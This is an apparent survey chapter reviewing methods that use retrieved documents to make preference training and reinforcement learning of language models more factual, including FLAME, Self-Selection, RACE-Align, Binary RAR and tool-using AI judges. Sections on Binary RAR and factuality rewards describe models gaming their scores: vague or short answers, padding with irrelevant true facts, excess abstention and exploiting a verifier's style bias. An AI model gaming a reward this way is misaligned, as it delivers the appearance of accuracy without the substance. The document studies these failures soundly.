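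The original Llama-2 model, with examples in its prompt but no further training, scored 53.1 on biographies. FLAME therefore recovered about half of the accuracy that the standard pipeline lost. The original model wrote much shorter biographies, with 15.3 correct and 13.5 incorrect facts, so some of its advantage came from including fewer facts. FLAME's model also gave less detail and made fewer false claims about an obscure actress than the standard model did.

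### Attempts to reproduce the gain

Amatya and colleagues retrained the 70-billion-parameter models in 2026. FLAME again beat the standard pipeline on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Its win rate was only 37.7%, which contradicts the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, and OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 version they used as a judge, so Amatya and colleagues substituted others. They trained each model only once and can't say how much the substitutions contributed to the lower win rate.

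In their results, FLAME's change to the fine-tuning answers raised the biography score by 0.7 points, compared with 4.8 in the original. The benefit of the factuality pairs replicated better. Standard DPO lowered the score by 2.3 points, while DPO with those pairs lowered it by 0.4.

Becker and colleagues also found little benefit from the fine-tuning step. With it, Qwen3 had a FactScore of 33.4 on biographies, against 34.1 when trained on human answers. The score rose to 39.9 when they checked the model's answers against Wikipedia and had another model rewrite them using only supported claims. Having a model write answers from memory keeps most facts unfamiliar to it out of the training data, but doesn't remove the errors it already makes.

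Neither group repeated the experiment that used retrieval-written answers as the preferred side. The only direct evidence for the fall to 23.5 is therefore Lin and colleagues' single run with a small, older model, although the work on unknown facts makes the result plausible.

### Keeping retrieval when the model answers

In *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also paired answers written with and without documents, but their trained models improved. In their retrieval-augmented system, Self-Selection, the model writes one short answer from memory and another from retrieved passages, each with an explanation, and then chooses between them.

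To train this choice, they built the Retrieval-Generation Preference (RGP) dataset. GPT-3.5 answered 11,756 questions from three existing datasets, once with retrieved passages and once without. It then compared each answer with the dataset's reference answer, and they kept only the 3,756 questions for which exactly one answer was correct. The correct answer became the preferred response, whether or not it came from retrieval. GPT-3.5 graded its own answers, but it used the reference answers as an outside standard.

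The team expanded the dataset to 21,928 pairs by treating answers to similar questions as additional wrong answers. Some of these labels may be wrong, since two similar questions can have the same answer.

The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
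| From memory | 34.0% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary RAG | 51.0% | 59.8% |
| Self-Selection before training | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Self-Selection after training | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The gain over ordinary RAG was 7.2 points on TriviaQA but only 2.6 on Natural Questions, or 13 of the 500 questions. With a Llama-2 model, Self-Selection scored 46.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 52.0% for SURE, an existing method that summarises the passages for each candidate answer. Of 100 sampled errors that the Mistral model still made on TriviaQA, 51 occurred because neither the model nor the passages had the necessary information, and only 12 because the model chose the wrong answer.

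*RPO* (2025) also selects pairs by correctness for a model that will use retrieval. The model answers some of the training questions correctly only with documents. It can answer others correctly from memory, but gets them wrong when the documents are misleading. The pairs teach the model when to rely on a document and when to ignore one.

### Whether the two results conflict

FLAME and Self-Selection both use retrieval-written answers, but they train the model to do different things. FLAME's experiment raises p(W | question), where W is the preferred answer, so the model has to produce the facts from memory. Self-Selection raises p(W | question, both answers), so the model only has to recognise the preferred answer in the prompt and repeat it, including facts such as a composer's birthplace.

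The labels differ as well. Weng and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of their questions because both answers were right or both were wrong. FLAME's experiment would have kept all of those questions and labeled the retrieval-written answer as preferred. It would have applied the same label when that answer was wrong and the closed-book answer was right.

Weng and colleagues also tested their trained Mistral model without the documents, which allows a closer comparison with FLAME. Answering from memory, the model did better than the original on TriviaQA and slightly worse on Natural Questions, a much smaller drop than the collapse in FLAME's biographies. But short answers leave little room for extra false claims, and this model had been trained to choose between answers, so the test doesn't show that retrieval-written preferences are safe for longer closed-book answers.

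The results are therefore compatible, but they don't establish which difference matters most. To find out, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same retrieval-written biographies, one with the passages in the training prompt and one without, and test both without passages.

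## A fully automated pipeline for traditional Chinese medicine

In the FLAME experiment, one model wrote both sides of each pair. *RACE-Align* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also preferred answers written with retrieval to closed-book ones, but used a different model for each side. The aim was to teach a small model to answer questions about traditional Chinese medicine (TCM), which has its own theory of illness and treatment. AI systems did all the writing and searching. The abstract lists accuracy among the improvements, but in the paper's tables the starting model is the most accurate.

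### How the pipeline makes a pair

Yan and colleagues took 5,000 questions from the public ShenNong-TCM dataset. Its developers had ChatGPT generate the data from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about things like herbs and symptoms, according to Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on a Traditional Chinese Medicine Knowledge Q&A Model*. So a model wrote even the original questions. The pipeline then works in five steps:

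1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrites the question to sound more natural and adds context.
2. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, answers the rewritten question without documents. Its raw reasoning and its answer together become the rejected response.
3. Grok DeepSearch, a web research tool from xAI, looks for material on the rewritten question, and the pipeline filters and condenses the results.
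4. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a chain of reasoning from the rewritten question and the retrieved material. Its instructions tell it to apply the theories of the field.
5. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a final answer to the original question, using the same material and following that reasoning. The reasoning and the answer become the preferred response.

No person or model compares the two responses. This avoids the circularity of a model judging its own work, but the labels are all correct only if Gemini with documents always answers better than Qwen3-235B without them. Yan and colleagues say that the web search ensures the factuality of the preferred responses, but no step in the pipeline checks this. Qwen3-235B is a capable model, so some of its rejected answers may well be more accurate than the preferred ones.

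Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,900 pairs and kept 100 for testing. They first ran SFT on the preferred responses, then DPO on the pairs, with the SFT model as the reference. The training prompts contained only the rewritten question, so the model had to learn to produce the retrieved facts from memory, as in FLAME's experiment.

### Richer answers, lower accuracy

Five volunteers with a background in TCM scored the responses to the 100 test questions without knowing which model had written them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers.

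| Measure | Original model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteers, out of 5** | | | |
| Accuracy and factuality | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Use of TCM thinking | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Logic and depth of reasoning | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Richness and insight | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 10** | | | |
| Accuracy | 8.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
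| Relevance | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Richness | 7.0 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

The claim of improved accuracy holds only relative to the SFT model. By both sets of scores, SFT made the model less accurate and DPO recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the original model was the most accurate, and they attribute this to its good control of hallucinations. But the original model also scored only 1.5 for TCM thinking, so it may have made fewer errors because it made fewer specialised claims. Counts of correct and incorrect claims, like those in the FactTune and FLAME experiments, would have helped to test this.

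The other gains look large, but the test was rough. Yan and colleagues also used the 100 test questions to choose the settings for SFT. They give average scores without showing how much the volunteers disagreed, and call the improvements significant without a statistical test. The volunteers' accuracy score covered several things, including whether a response fitted TCM knowledge and made good use of retrieved knowledge, but it did not measure whether the recommended treatments work.

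Gemini 2.5 Pro is also closely related to the model that wrote the preferred responses, so it may have scored the models trained on those responses too highly (preference leakage, which a later section covers). This bias would have raised their accuracy scores, so it can't explain why those scores fell. It could explain some of the gains in richness and relevance, although the volunteers also saw a large gain in richness.

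Word overlap with a set of reference answers rose as well, from 0.55 to 0.62 on one common measure. Yan and colleagues don't say who wrote the reference answers. If they were Gemini's preferred answers, this result mostly shows that the model learned to imitate Gemini.

### Many differences under one label

The table lists what separates the two sides of every RACE-Align pair.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
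|---|---|---|
| Writer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Documents | Web material | None |
| Reasoning | Composed on instruction, using TCM theory | The model's raw reasoning |
| Final answer | Follows instructions on format and tone | Written directly after the reasoning |
| Question answered | Original | Rewritten |

The trained model can lower its DPO loss by learning any of these differences. It could learn facts from the web material, or it could learn Gemini's layout and a habit of mentioning the Five Elements, a TCM theory, and the preference label would be the same in either case. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that preference training can amplify a bias that tends to accompany high quality, even when annotators do not favour the bias itself.

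Two examples from Wang and colleagues show that retrieved documents can change more than the facts in a model's answer. They built a separate TCM model and compared its answers with and without passages from classical medical books. Asked about a traditional formula called Sansheng Yin, the model gave the wrong ingredients without the passages and the right ones with them. But when someone asked which herbs to take for a dry mouth and coughing up blood, the model without the passages told the person to see a doctor immediately, because the cause could be a disease of the lungs, heart or blood. With the passages, it suggested a deficiency of "kidney yin", recommended two herbal preparations, and advised seeing a doctor only if the symptoms were severe.

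If a pipeline always prefers the answer written with documents, the model learns to be accurate from the pair about Sansheng Yin but less cautious from the pair about coughing up blood. The volunteers in the RACE-Align test might have scored the herbal answer higher for TCM thinking and richness, and none of their five scores was for safety.

It may also matter which model writes the rejected responses. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models, including the 1.7-billion-parameter one, to imitate either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The rejected responses therefore come from a model closely related to the one being trained, and perhaps from its teacher. If so, DPO would push the model away from behaviors it learned from that teacher, both good and bad. There is no sign of much harm in the accuracy scores, which rose between SFT and DPO.

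### Learning the writer instead of the quality

RACE-Align labels responses by which model wrote them, as the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 did. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) worked out how much such a dataset reveals through style alone.

Take any feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as the use of headings. Let p be the share of the preferred writer's responses that have it, and q the share of the rejected writer's. Someone who sees only this feature, and tosses a coin when both responses have it or both lack it, will pick the preferred response with probability

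1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

If Gemini used headings in 90% of its answers and Qwen in 20%, headings alone would identify the preferred response 85% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference between them stays the same. Overall averages can also conceal a difference. One model may use more headings for questions about herbs and the other for questions about diagnosis, so that the totals match while headings still predict the label within each topic.

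Curci and colleagues then tested this on real data. They started with an existing DPO dataset, which had responses from many models and labels from an AI judge. They kept its prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a fixed pair of models, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. For a small OLMo 2 model, training on the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average, even though the larger models wrote better responses.

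Length was an obvious clue in some pairs. Responses from the larger Qwen3 model were longer in about 82% of cases. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length but still produced worse models, so Curci and colleagues looked at formatting. On mathematics problems, they gave a simple classifier 11 formatting features and no information about length or correctness. It ranked a preferred response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another, compared with 50% by chance.

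During training, the models also learned to tell preferred responses from rejected ones much more reliably with fixed pairs than with the original data, but they did no better on the benchmarks. This fits the idea that they were learning style but doesn't prove it, because the original dataset had an AI judge as well as more writers, and Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and retrain. With nine writers and still no judge, three of four trained models improved more than with fixed pairs, but much less than with the original data.

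Judges can learn the same shortcut. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined human preferences between pairs of emotion descriptions, with each description in a pair written by a different model. A rule that picked whichever model usually won matched the human label on 66% of pairs. On the pairs where people preferred the other model's description, trained judges still picked the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time. In RACE-Align, the same rule would match the label on every pair, because Gemini always wins.

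The gains from DPO may be more than superficial, but they are weak evidence about their cause. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example from mathematics in *Decomposing the Delta*. They had one model write all the responses and varied only whether the final answers were correct. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones raised the trained model's score from about 71% to 73%, but the score also rose slightly when they preferred incorrect answers to correct ones. If they hadn't tested the reversed preference, they could easily have credited the whole gain to correctness.

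### Experiments that would separate the causes

Yan and colleagues compared the original model, the SFT model and the DPO model. Both trained models learned from responses that Gemini wrote using retrieved evidence, so no comparison isolates the effect of retrieval. Responses from a stronger model might have been enough to produce the gains without retrieval, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that even the benefit of a bigger contrast between preferred and rejected responses comes largely from better preferred responses.

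*ALAS* (2025) did include such a comparison for a similar pipeline, which researches a topic on the web, writes its own training data and then trains a model with SFT and DPO. Without the research step, the questions and answers it wrote about new features were superficial or wrong, and training on them did not improve factual accuracy. That result may not carry over to TCM, because much of TCM is centuries old and Gemini may already know it, while new features are often missing from what a model learned in training.

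The effect of retrieval can also depend on other changes to the model, such as fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested their model on 100 multiple-choice questions about TCM, with and without fine-tuning, and with and without retrieval. The scores below combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.4 | 36.0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 50.5 | 64.0 |

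Retrieval didn't change the original model's score but added 13.5 points after fine-tuning. This model used the documents while answering, unlike RACE-Align, but in both cases we can't tell what retrieval contributed from a single run that changes everything at once.

A few extra training runs would show much more about RACE-Align. In each run, Gemini would follow the same writing steps and instructions, and every response would answer the same version of the question.

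| Preferred response | Rejected response | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with documents | Qwen3-235B without | Documents, writer and style |
| Gemini without documents | Qwen3-235B without | Writer and style |
| Gemini with documents | Gemini without | Documents and their effects on style |
| One of two Gemini responses, at random | The other | Nothing consistent |

If the models from the top two runs did equally well, the documents added little. The third run directly tests whether preferring answers written with documents helps when the same model writes both answers in each pair. The random labels show how much of any change comes from DPO training itself.

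Documents may also make answers longer and more detailed, so another run should match the two sides on length and number of claims. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) used several of these controls in a medical setting. The researchers built four versions of the data from the same prompts and candidate responses, including one with random pairs and random labels. They trained a model on each version three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

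Another way to keep the preferred and rejected responses alike is to revise one into the other. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a stronger model improved an existing response, and the revision became the preferred response. The resulting pairs were far more alike in wording than those from the other methods tested. For TCM, Gemini could take its own closed-book answer and change only the claims that the documents contradict. The two responses about Sansheng Yin would then differ in little besides the ingredients.

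The comparison between SFT and DPO also needs a control. The DPO model had all of the SFT model's training plus the DPO stage, so a fair baseline would continue SFT with a similar amount of compute. Without that baseline, the rise in accuracy from 3.0 to 3.8 could come from the rejected responses or just from longer training.

Finally, testing accuracy requires questions that can be scored without relying on a grader's preferences and that nobody used to choose the training settings. *LingLanMedBench* (2026) includes questions with fixed answers from China's official TCM qualification examination. These would show whether the model had learned the field's standard teaching, but they wouldn't catch invented details in a long answer, so people with TCM training would still need to check individual claims.

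## Retrieved evidence as a reward during training

RACE-Align built all its preference pairs before training began, so the small model never got feedback on answers it had written itself. Online reinforcement learning can use retrieved documents to score a model's own answers while it trains. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a checker scores each one against retrieved pages, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely before the model writes the next batch.

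*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. The paper was presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

### How Binary RAR scores an answer

The web searches happen before training, because searching for every new answer would be too slow.

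1. GPT-4.1 picks prompts from WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's models. It keeps prompts whose existing responses contain facts that someone could check.
2. Software sends each existing response to Google as a query and stores up to ten of the pages it finds. It drops the prompt if it finds fewer than three.
3. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, the system selects eight passages from the stored pages using BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.
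4. Qwen3-32B, the verifier, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages, and returns 0 or 1.

Under the verifier's instructions, one wrong date, name or number fails the whole answer. An omission doesn't count as an error, nor does a claim that the passages don't mention, so an answer of "I don't know" passes.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the group of eight, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, and the passing answers get about +1.7 and the failing ones about −0.6. This works much like a set of preference pairs in which every passing answer is preferred to every failing one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

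### What training does to the answers that pass

In the formula for the best possible trained model, a pass/fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the probabilities of failing answers unchanged. All the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose β is 0.5, so the multiplier for passing is e², or about 7.4. Suppose also that the model gives only three answers when someone asks about Qomolangma. The probabilities are invented.

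| Answer | Verdict | Before | Before × multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct height, no false claims | Pass | 30% | 2.22 | 62% |
| Correct height, and a false date for the English name that no stored page mentions | Pass | 10% | 0.74 | 21% |
| Height of 8,868.86 metres | Fail | 60% | 0.60 | 17% |

Answers that contain an error fall from 70% of the total to 38%. But the share of answers with the false date more than doubles, and fully correct answers remain three times as common as they are. As β gets smaller, the failing answer disappears, the fully correct answer approaches 75%, and the one with the false date approaches 25%. So the reward can remove one error while amplifying another, even if the verifier follows its instructions perfectly.

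The same arithmetic explains why the model might learn to abstain. If it answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is wrong otherwise, removing the wrong answers leaves equal shares of correct answers and abstentions. If it answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time, the same filtering leaves only about 5% abstentions. Abstention therefore grows most on questions the model usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling them as hard.

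Long answers have more chances to fail. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of contradicting a page, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21%. Training would then favour shorter answers even though all passing answers get the same reward.

The ICML summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a theoretical result that the method preserves the distribution of error-free responses. The constant three-to-one ratio in the worked example illustrates this. "Error-free" here means only that the verifier found no contradiction.

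Real training may not preserve the ratio. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) argues that a network that can't match the exact solution may collapse onto a few passing answers when β is small. In one toy example, the ideal split between three passing answers is 20%, 44% and 36%. One imperfect model stays close to that split and passes 93% of the time. Another gives a single answer 88% of the time and passes 98% of the time. When β is small enough, the second model scores better on the training objective because its pass rate is higher.

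### Fewer false claims and more abstention

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They compared Binary RAR with DPO and with a reward from VeriScore, a successor to FactScore that works similarly. For DPO, they sampled eight answers per prompt and paired the two that differed most in VeriScore, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. Apart from the length rule, this is close to FactTune's method.

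In the table, long-form hallucination is the average share of claims that retrieved passages do not support, on a biography benchmark and on WildHallucinations, which asks about real people, places and technologies. Short-form hallucination is the average share of wrong answers on PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure. The last column is the average score on ten tests of general ability.

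| Model | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| with DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| with VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| with Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 68.7% | 58.7 |
| with DPO | 58.7% | 68.5% | 58.1 |
| with VeriScore reward | 46.9% | 62.2% | 57.5 |
| with Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 58.2 |

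The paper's headline result is a 39.3% relative fall in long-form hallucination for the 8B model, from 61.9% to 37.5%. The paper also reports a drop from 76.2% to 45.8% for biographies alone. According to the abstract, the model gave 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, but those are falls in percentage points, from 71.2% to 26.8% and from 50.0% to 28.3%. The relative reductions are about 62% and 43%.

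Binary RAR's advantage over VeriScore also depends on the test. For the 8B model, the long-form advantage comes almost entirely from biographies, where the hallucination rate was 45.8% with Binary RAR and 51.7% with VeriScore. On WildHallucinations, the rates were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The advantage is much larger on short questions, mostly because the Binary RAR model learned to abstain.

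After training, the 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, so correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%. Under the formula, correct answers should have become more common, so the real model abstained somewhat more than the ideal one would. It still retained the knowledge, since it got 20.6% right when the prompt required a best guess, compared with 20.2% before training.

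Something similar happened in the biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model stopped making were false.

When the reward was an AI judge's score for general quality, with no retrieved evidence, reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's hallucination rate on long answers to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

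The evidence that Binary RAR leaves other abilities intact is good but not fully independent, because Chen, Asai and colleagues reported results on the same general benchmarks they used to decide when to stop training. They stopped if a checkpoint fell by more than 10% on any of them. Despite this rule, the model trained with VeriScore fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests. The model trained with Binary RAR scored 53.9.

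Models can cheat by writing vaguer or shorter answers, although the ICML page for *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also says, in its summary for general readers, that they can't. In the paper's own experiments, one model trained with β at 0.001 earned high rewards with short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval results got worse. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.003 for the 4B model and 0.001 for the 8B model, so the safe value may differ between models.

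### How a model can game a factuality score

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) encountered it in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they used VeriScore to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As with FactScore, a model can get a high score by making only a few safe claims. If the reward also counts supported claims, the model can add true statements that have little to do with the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

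Their solution was to combine three scores:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web search results support. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on overall quality. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

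The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 1/2 on the first term, while an answer with 49 claims, all correct, scores 49/50.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions that require long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
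|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone did not make these answers less detailed. The number of supported claims rose, perhaps partly because the formula penalises very short answers, but GPT-4o gave the answers a lower win rate. Adding a reward for detail gave the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with general facts.

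Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore rewarded their main model for accuracy and quality but not detail. This model was 23.1 points more accurate than the original and made 23% more supported claims. They also trained a model with DPO, which reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. They attribute the difference to both the broader reward and online training. They matched the answers in each DPO pair for length but did not otherwise consider quality, so the fairer comparison is with the online model rewarded for accuracy alone, which won 43.5%. By that measure, most of the gap came from the quality score.

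This also affects the comparison with Binary RAR. According to Chen, Asai and colleagues, their VeriScore baseline rewarded the share of supported claims and had no separate score for quality. Its poor AlpacaEval result shows the danger of using VeriScore alone and may not apply to the combined reward.

They tested several rewards closer to their own. One turned VeriScore into a pass or fail by setting a threshold of 0.5, and another gave credit for the share of claims that no page contradicted. A third had the same verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. All three reduced answer quality. With the second, the model wrote true but less relevant statements, and with the third it exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Giving partial credit and scoring claims separately both seem to create ways to exploit the reward that a single verdict on the whole answer avoids.

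### Results from other teams

Later results for Binary RAR are less encouraging. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models with Binary RAR as a baseline for their own method. They scored each model by combining the share and number of its supported claims, then averaged the scores over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | With Binary RAR | With combined VeriScore reward |
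|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

Neither reward much improved the two Qwen3 models used in the original experiments. The results conflict most on biographies, which both teams tested. Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's share of supported claims fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas in the original experiment it rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. Llama's average score improved, but only because it made more supported claims. The share of its claims that were supported stayed at about 63%.

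Researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, and Binary RAR is sensitive to β. The two teams also used different models to check the claims. These differences could explain some of the conflict, but the gap between a 30-point gain and no gain is large enough that the original result needs an independent replication with the same settings.

A stricter pass/fail reward can reduce unsupported claims but make answers less complete. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 only if every factual sentence was supported by a document in the prompt or, if there was none, by general knowledge. Binary RAR would pass a claim that no page mentions, but the same claim could fail here. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with no unsupported sentence rose from 21.4% to 41.2%. But a score for how much of the necessary information the answers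 covered fell from 0.459 to 0.334, and the model also got worse at creative writing.

Wang and colleagues got a better balance by adding partial credit for covering points on a checklist that other AI models had written for each question. Coverage then rose to 0.499, but only 27.3% of answers were fully supported. The training prompts and other settings differ from Binary RAR's, so comparing the two experiments can't establish exactly what is lost under the stricter rule.

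### Where the circularity remains

Binary RAR's labels draw on retrieved pages from outside the trained model, but other models still decide which pages to store and what they prove. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same family as both trained models and may have been their teacher. This shared background should matter little when a passage plainly gives a different height for Qomolangma than the response does, but it could matter more when a passage is ambiguous and the verifier relies on what it learned in training.

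Chen, Asai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models to score the long answers in the final test, so the gains don't only reflect agreement between two Qwen models. Training a second copy with a verifier from another model family would show how much the choice of verifier matters.

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is more circular in one respect, because the judge that supplies W is the original Llama model, which compares the new answer with one of its own. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced the risk to their conclusions by using GPT-4o for the final comparison, but no human checked the answers for accuracy or quality.

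Binary RAR's choice of pages also depends on a model. The paper calls the existing WildChat response the "ground-truth response", but an OpenAI model wrote it, and GPT-4.1 selected it for containing checkable facts, not for being correct. If that response covers the height of Qomolangma and the first ascent, the search will mostly return pages about those subjects. A new answer that invents the date when the mountain got its English name may pass because the search didn't cover it. If the existing response contains an error, the search may also favour pages that repeat it (discussed in a later section).

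Searching again for each new answer would cover more of the answer's claims, but it would be slower, and the queries would depend on the trained model's wording.

The final test gives some reassurance about claims that no page mentions. It counted any claim that the retrieved passages didn't support as a hallucination, including the kind that could pass during training. Hallucination still fell sharply, which suggests that the model did not simply replace errors that the pages contradict with errors that they don't mention. But the benchmarks mostly cover subjects with pages to check against, and Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped training prompts for which they found fewer than three pages. The model therefore got no direct feedback on the most poorly documented subjects, where false claims are also the hardest to catch.

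## AI judges that search the web before choosing

Binary RAR's verifier only checks whether an answer contradicts some stored pages. A judge that labels preference pairs must also weigh accuracy against the other qualities that make a response better, and it can search while comparing the two responses. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges a web search tool and a code interpreter, then tested them on pairs where the better response was already known.

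### How the system reaches a preference

One of their test prompts asks what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The first response says that the tower has nine storeys and that sabotage may have contributed to its lean. The second gives it eight storeys and doesn't mention sabotage, and the correct label favours it. The system handles such a pair in three steps:

1. A language model answers fixed questions about each response, such as whether it contains facts that a web search could check or reads like an encyclopedia page. Its answers determine which tools to run: a fact-checker, a code checker or a mathematics checker. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge labels the pair. If tools seem useful for only one response, the system picks at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.
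2. The fact-checker splits each response into claims and rewrites them to make sense alone, so "it has nine storeys" becomes "the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys". It searches the web up to three times per claim, and the model decides whether the results support it. The other two checkers write and run code.
3. The model reads the prompt, both responses and the tool results, in which every claim has a tick or a cross. It then picks a response, not necessarily the one with fewer crosses, and gives a short reason.

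### Agreement with known labels

For long factual answers, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two similar responses to each of 100 prompts. They then inserted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one of the responses. For code, they paired a correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4 for each of 310 competition problems.

The tools were compared with several ordinary judges. The simplest asks a model which text is better. ArenaHard, a widely used judge, gives GPT-4o longer instructions and has it write its own answer first. In the table, random guessing would score 50%.

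| Task | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code | GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 88% | 93% |

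On factual answers, switching from the simple prompt to ArenaHard raised agreement by 15 points without any search, and adding the tools raised it by only about two more points. Excluding ties, human annotators agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The planted errors also suited a checker that examines claims one at a time, which might do worse on a response that misleads by omission.

The ordinary judges did worse than chance on code, tending to prefer GPT-4's failed solutions to correct ones. Findeis and colleagues suggest self-preference as a possible cause, though the judges may just have liked GPT-4's coding style. Running the code corrected most of this and produced their largest gain, but that gain did not come from retrieved documents.

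### Where the tools failed

Agreement reached only about 56% when judges used the tools on 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and ArenaHard did better without tools. On an easier coding test, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, the tools lowered agreement by up to 9 points, possibly because the code-running step added noise.

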